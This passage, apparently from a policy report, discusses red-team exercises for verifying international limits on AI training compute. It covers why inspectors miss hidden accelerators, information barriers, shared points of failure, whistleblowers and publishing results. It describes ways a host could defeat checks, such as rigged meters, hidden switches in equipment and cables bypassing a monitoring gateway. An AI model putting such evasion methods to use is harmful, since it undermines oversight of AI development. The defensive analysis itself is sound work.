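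Governments negotiating over AI would face a similar choice. *Verification for International AI Governance* gives the example of a perfect system that covers 80% of a country's computing hardware. Whether the other 20% is a serious problem depends on the agreement's purpose, and the paper leaves that decision to political leaders. It adds that no past agreement has been perfectly verifiable. For a limit on training runs, Daley says governments would have to settle how large an undeclared run inspectors must be able to detect, with what probability and how quickly.

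Daley expects opponents of an agreement to present every imaginable way of cheating as proof that nobody can verify it. He recommends that the parties agree in advance on which threats to test and publish the results with their margins of uncertainty, to make it harder to demand a new standard each time a deal comes close. If inspectors caught the host in all ten of ten rounds, the published range for its chance of escaping detection would be 0% to 26%, and Washington and Beijing might well disagree about whether that was low enough.

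## What to change when the host succeeds

A detection rate shows how often inspectors miss a violation, but not why. Suppose inspectors visit the small data center in the earlier illustration and report "no violation." The control team then opens the fifth room and shows them 64 undeclared accelerators among the bank's servers. The organizers could respond by demanding more access, retraining the inspectors or buying a better meter, but two of these would probably waste money.

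### Why the inspectors missed it

The 64 accelerators draw about 77 kilowatts, far more than eight ordinary servers would, so a power reading could have exposed the violation. The access rules may have kept the inspectors away from the meter, or they may have read it without realizing that the number was too high for a bank. The host may also have rigged the meter, in which case the inspectors reasoned correctly from a false number.

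| Why the inspectors lacked the evidence | How the control team could tell | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The access rules forbade it | Nothing the inspectors could have obtained differed between compliant and violating rounds | Narrower exclusions, or a substitute measurement |
| They could have had it but missed it | A new team finds the violation using the same access and records | Better training, more time or more inspectors |
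| The host falsified it | The control team's own hidden instrument disagrees with the one the inspectors used | Equipment that both sides trust |

Clues look obvious once somebody has pointed to the hiding place, so the new team should not know the answer. It should also receive records from compliant rounds. If it accuses honest hosts as often as cheating ones, the first team didn't overlook a useful clue.

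The organizers should then test the remedy against a new concealment team that knows about it. A host that can no longer rig the meter will look for the next-easiest method, so repeating the old trick would show only that it no longer works.

### Smaller exclusions and better preparation

A host that locks a whole room to protect a customer's name excludes more than it needs to. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows narrower protections, such as removing papers, covering equipment, logging off computers or, in exceptional cases, admitting only individual inspectors. In the bank's room, the host could cover the labels and screens and let one inspector count the servers. The control team would have to measure disclosure again, because even a covered room can reveal something about the customer.

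Hosts can grant some access more easily if inspectors ask for it early. Baker and colleagues describe how the IAEA checks a facility's design, including by visiting during construction, to make sure it has no hidden rooms or piping. Inspectors could do the same at a data center before any customer moved in, though they would have to watch for later alterations.

If the inspectors had the evidence and missed it, they may also miss whatever more access would show them. The lessons from British trial inspections in Tucker's report include setting priorities, using all of the team's expertise and not letting the equipment become the focus of the mission. Before reading the meter, for example, inspectors could work out how much power the bank's servers should need. Practicing against one concealment team may mostly teach inspectors that team's habits, which is another reason to bring in a new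 team.

### The duty to offer other evidence

Sometimes the host has a good reason to withhold the decisive evidence. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a host that gives less than full access must make "every reasonable effort to provide alternative means" of resolving the suspicion. It must make a similar effort for each building, container or vehicle that it closes or covers. The treaty suggests partly removing a cover, or letting inspectors look into a room from its entrance. States that protect confidential information must still demonstrate compliance, and they may not use managed access to conceal a violation.

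At the locked fifth hall, the host might offer a look through the doorway, the bank's contract or a power reading instead of entry. An alternative is useful only if it would probably look different at a cheating site. Inspectors in the doorway would see racks of servers whether or not the host was cheating, and the contract could be genuine even if the bank used only half the room. A reading from the inspectors' own meter would be more informative. Organizers could have the host offer each alternative in both compliant and violating rounds, then compare the inspectors' verdicts.

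The treaty doesn't define a "reasonable" effort, and the host decides whether to lift a cover. If the host's offer is poor, the inspectors can say so in their final report, which must assess the host's cooperation and how far the access allowed them to do their job. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) reports that no state had yet exercised its right to a challenge inspection, so there is no precedent from a real one. An AI agreement could instead specify which measurements inspectors may take whenever the host closes a particular kind of room. The concealment team would prepare for those measurements, so an exercise should test them before negotiators rely on them.

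### Equipment that reports only an agreed answer

An information barrier lets equipment measure something sensitive but report only what both sides agreed beforehand to reveal. For example, Norway and the United Kingdom built a radiation detector that gave its results with green and red lights and erased its data after each one. A data center might have a sealed power meter that shows green if the bank's room draws less than 40 kilowatts. The isolated computers proposed for recomputation follow the same principle.

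*Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems* (MacArthur, Hauck and Thron, 2012) points out that the barrier also hides evidence from the inspectors. An inspector who sees a green lamp can't check the reading behind it. The parties therefore need both certification, which checks that the equipment doesn't reveal the host's secrets, and authentication, which checks that its results are correct.

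Secrets can leak in ways that are easy to overlook. *Authentication and Certification Approaches for Information Barriers* (Tolk, 2007) gives the example of a radiation detector that finishes its count quickly, which would indicate a stronger source. Inspectors could also learn too much by asking too many questions. If they are allowed to change the meter's threshold each time, seven yes-or-no answers can identify any whole number from 0 to 127, because each answer halves the remaining possibilities. The host would have to limit the number of questions as well as the content of each answer.

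It is harder to test whether equipment has been rigged to give false results. Tolk warns that ordinary performance tests will not detect a "hidden switch," which makes equipment work correctly during testing and give altered results in use. The second filament that technicians hid in a mass spectrometer in 1967 worked much like this. Tolk's countermeasures include buying parts anonymously, so that an adversary doesn't know which ones to alter, and taking randomly chosen devices apart in a trusted laboratory.

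MacArthur and colleagues turn random choice into a procedure:

1. Both sides design the equipment together.
2. The host certifies several identical copies.
3. The inspectors randomly choose one copy to use and at least one other to take home and examine.
4. Both sides test the chosen copy at the site, then use it for the inspection.

Suppose the host certifies ten copies. The inspectors pick one at random to use and another to take home to their laboratory, which can always detect a rigged copy. If the host rigs all ten, the inspectors will catch it. Its best strategy is to rig five, which gives it a 28% chance that the inspectors use a rigged copy and take home an honest one. If they take home three copies instead, the host does best by rigging two, and its chance of escaping detection while the inspectors use a rigged copy falls to 13%.

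These figures also depend on nobody altering the copies after the draw. More importantly, MacArthur and colleagues assume that both parties are committed to the agreement and explicitly set aside the case where one isn't. Exercises in which the host hides a violation test that case, so the concealment team should be free to rig some copies or try to swap the chosen one.

The gateway design in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* is meant to work without a processor that both sides trust. A passive splitter in the fiber-optic cable lets the host see, but not change, exactly what the device sends to the inspectors, so the host can check that they receive only the agreed hashes. The paper estimates that a demonstration device would cost about as much as a small engineering team for a few months. The design still depends on physical monitoring of the site, because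 a second cable that bypassed the gateway would defeat it.

### Returning or staying

Neither better equipment nor repeated visits will help if the host moves the chips out before each visit. In the Chamberlain scenario, inspectors had a one-in-three chance of entering a room that contained evidence. Three visits with a new draw each time would raise this to about 70%, but inspectors would find nothing if the host cleared the room before every visit.

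Inspectors can also stay on site. Andersson Sundén and colleagues recall that thirty Americans lived beside a Soviet missile factory in Votkinsk for thirteen years under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty. They watched every truck that left, to confirm that none carried a banned missile. Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. Scher proposes full-time auditors at some AI companies and cites the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which has stationed inspectors at every US nuclear power plant since 1978.

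Cameras and sensors can do some of this work. Andersson Sundén and colleagues at Uppsala studied 99 verification arrangements from 33 treaties and found that inspectors from international institutions used remote monitoring at eight to nine times the rate of inspectors sent by the parties. They recommend continuous monitoring as the main safeguard for AI, with visits as a backup. However, their data show what governments have agreed to, not how often inspectors caught violations. Monitoring equipment stays in the host's building for years, which gives the host time to learn how to defeat it.

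The team also wants unusual readings to trigger inspections automatically, because governments have been reluctant to accuse a violator that has a powerful ally. In *Who Watches?*, Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues used the same database and found that international institutions conducted nine of 13 challenge verifications, although they accounted for only 21% of all arrangements. An automatic trigger would spare governments from making the accusation, but if false alarms were common, it would repeatedly send inspectors to honest hosts.

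An agreement could also ban concealment itself. Inspectors who proved that a host had disguised a cooling plant could then report a violation without finding the chips. Honest hosts also cover things, so the agreement would have to distinguish covers that the host has declared from disguises that it hasn't. All seven bans on concealment in the Uppsala data are in bilateral treaties, as are all ten promises not to interfere with the other side's satellites and other national means of surveillance. The count of bans presumably leaves out looser provisions, since the Chemical Weapons Convention, which is multilateral, also forbids hosts to use managed access to hide a violation.

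### Six approaches that may not fail separately

Baker and colleagues propose six "largely independent" ways to verify an AI agreement, each of which could in principle check compliance on its own.

| Approach | Where the evidence comes from | What a host might try |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | The chips' own records | Exploiting a flaw in the chip |
| Network taps | Data passing between chips | Sending data by another route |
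| External sensors, with recomputation | Power use and reruns of declared work | Faking the readings or the declared work |
| Whistleblower programs | Employees who decide to report | Using a small, loyal group |
| Interviews | Employees' answers and contradictions | Rehearsing a false story |
| National intelligence | Informants, intercepted messages and hacking | Counterintelligence |

Suppose three approaches each miss 40% of violations. If they fail independently, all three miss the same violation only 6.4% of the time. Now suppose all three send their results through one server that the host supplies, and there is a 20% chance the host has secretly taken control of it. If controlling the server lets the host falsify every result, the chance that all three miss a violation rises to about 25%. Adding more approaches that use the same server could never bring that chance below 20%.

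The shared component could also be a clock that several sensors depend on, or a contractor who installed them all. Whistleblower programs and interviews rely on the same employees, whom a security service could intimidate together. In an exercise, the control team could let the concealment team take over one component at a time and count how many checks fail each time. The parties should then replace or duplicate the components whose takeover disables the most checks, which may be cheaper than adding a seventh approach.

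Baker and colleagues point out that people can also expose tampering with the technical checks, because somebody has to find the flaw, alter the device or swap the part. They count 287 listed contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 to Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. If 300 people knew about a violation and each had an independent 1% chance of reporting it, there would be a 95% chance that at least one of them would. With ten people, the chance would be about 10%. A host would therefore try to keep the group small, which will get easier as AI systems take over more of the research.

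Governments can improve these odds by rewarding and protecting whistleblowers. Scher suggests modeling the rewards on a US Securities and Exchange Commission program that offers whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalties collected and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Scher also suggests asylum for whistleblowers and their families. A mock inspection can test whether a message reaches the inspectors and whether they act on it, but not whether a real employee would send one, because a player who betrays the host team risks nothing.

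### Objections to holding the exercises

Exercises could teach violators how to cheat, but they may help inspectors more, because a determined government can already rehearse at its own sites. That advantage depends on fixing the flaws the exercises find. Baker and colleagues note that manufacturers usually can't repair a hardware flaw once they have made the chip, and that replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. If a concealment team found a flaw like that, the details could be useful to violators for years, so the organizers would have a strong reason to keep them secret.

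Companies may also refuse to let mock inspectors near real secrets, so the control team can plant invented ones, as in the earlier illustration. Norway and the United Kingdom likewise kept real weapons secrets out of their exercise, partly by designing the mock facility from generic building blocks. *AI Integrity* (2026) proposes government-funded teams to attack AI companies' systems, which raises a similar problem because an attack on a real training run could irreversibly corrupt the model and waste millions of dollars of computing. The proposal accepts some loss of realism for the sake of safety but expresses doubt about whether attacks on test systems would be realistic enough.

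A mock data center lacks the years of maintenance records and the employees with grudges that might help inspectors at a real site. It also has fewer odd but innocent features to confuse them. Inspectors' success at a mock site is therefore weak evidence that they would succeed at a real one. A failure can be more useful if it has a specific cause, such as a meter that the host can rig, because a real host could rig the same meter. Organizers could test methods at a mock site first, then take inspectors to a working data center with an honest host to see how many false alarms its odd but innocent features cause.

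### What to publish

Published failures could weaken confidence in an agreement. Similarly, Tucker writes that the first real challenge inspection could damage the chemical treaty's credibility and deterrent value if inspectors handled it badly. A potential violator could also learn its odds from a published detection rate of 40%. But keeping the rate secret wouldn't make the inspectors any better, and governments might sign an agreement believing its checks were stronger than they were.

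Secret results also can't persuade a rival. If Washington told Beijing that its private exercises had produced a 90% detection rate, Beijing would have little reason to believe it, since Washington might make the same claim after a failure. Baker and colleagues suggest that it may be best to let the public examine some details of verification methods and keep others confidential, so that both known and unknown checks deter violations.

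The organizers of a mock inspection could publish the access rules, the number of rounds, the concealment team's resources, the detection and false alarm rates, and the number of misses from each kind of cause. They could withhold the steps that defeated a particular device, at least until someone had fixed it. The Chemical Weapons Convention makes a similar distinction. The OPCW may release general information about how states are carrying out the treaty if its members approve, but it needs a state's consent to publish most other information about that state.

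If the organizers published how often the host succeeded but withheld its methods, outsiders couldn't check whether a trick was ingenious or merely exploited a careless mistake in the exercise. They would also have to trust the organizers' claim that a repair had worked. Rival governments could reduce this problem by taking part, with each side supplying a team to hide violations from the other's inspectors. Tolk similarly recommends that all parties to an agreement look for vulnerabilities in the equipment.

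A government that might one day want to cheat has a reason not to use its best trick in a mock inspection. Its team could find a flaw in the meter, say nothing and lose the round. The published detection rate would be the same as if the team had found no flaw.
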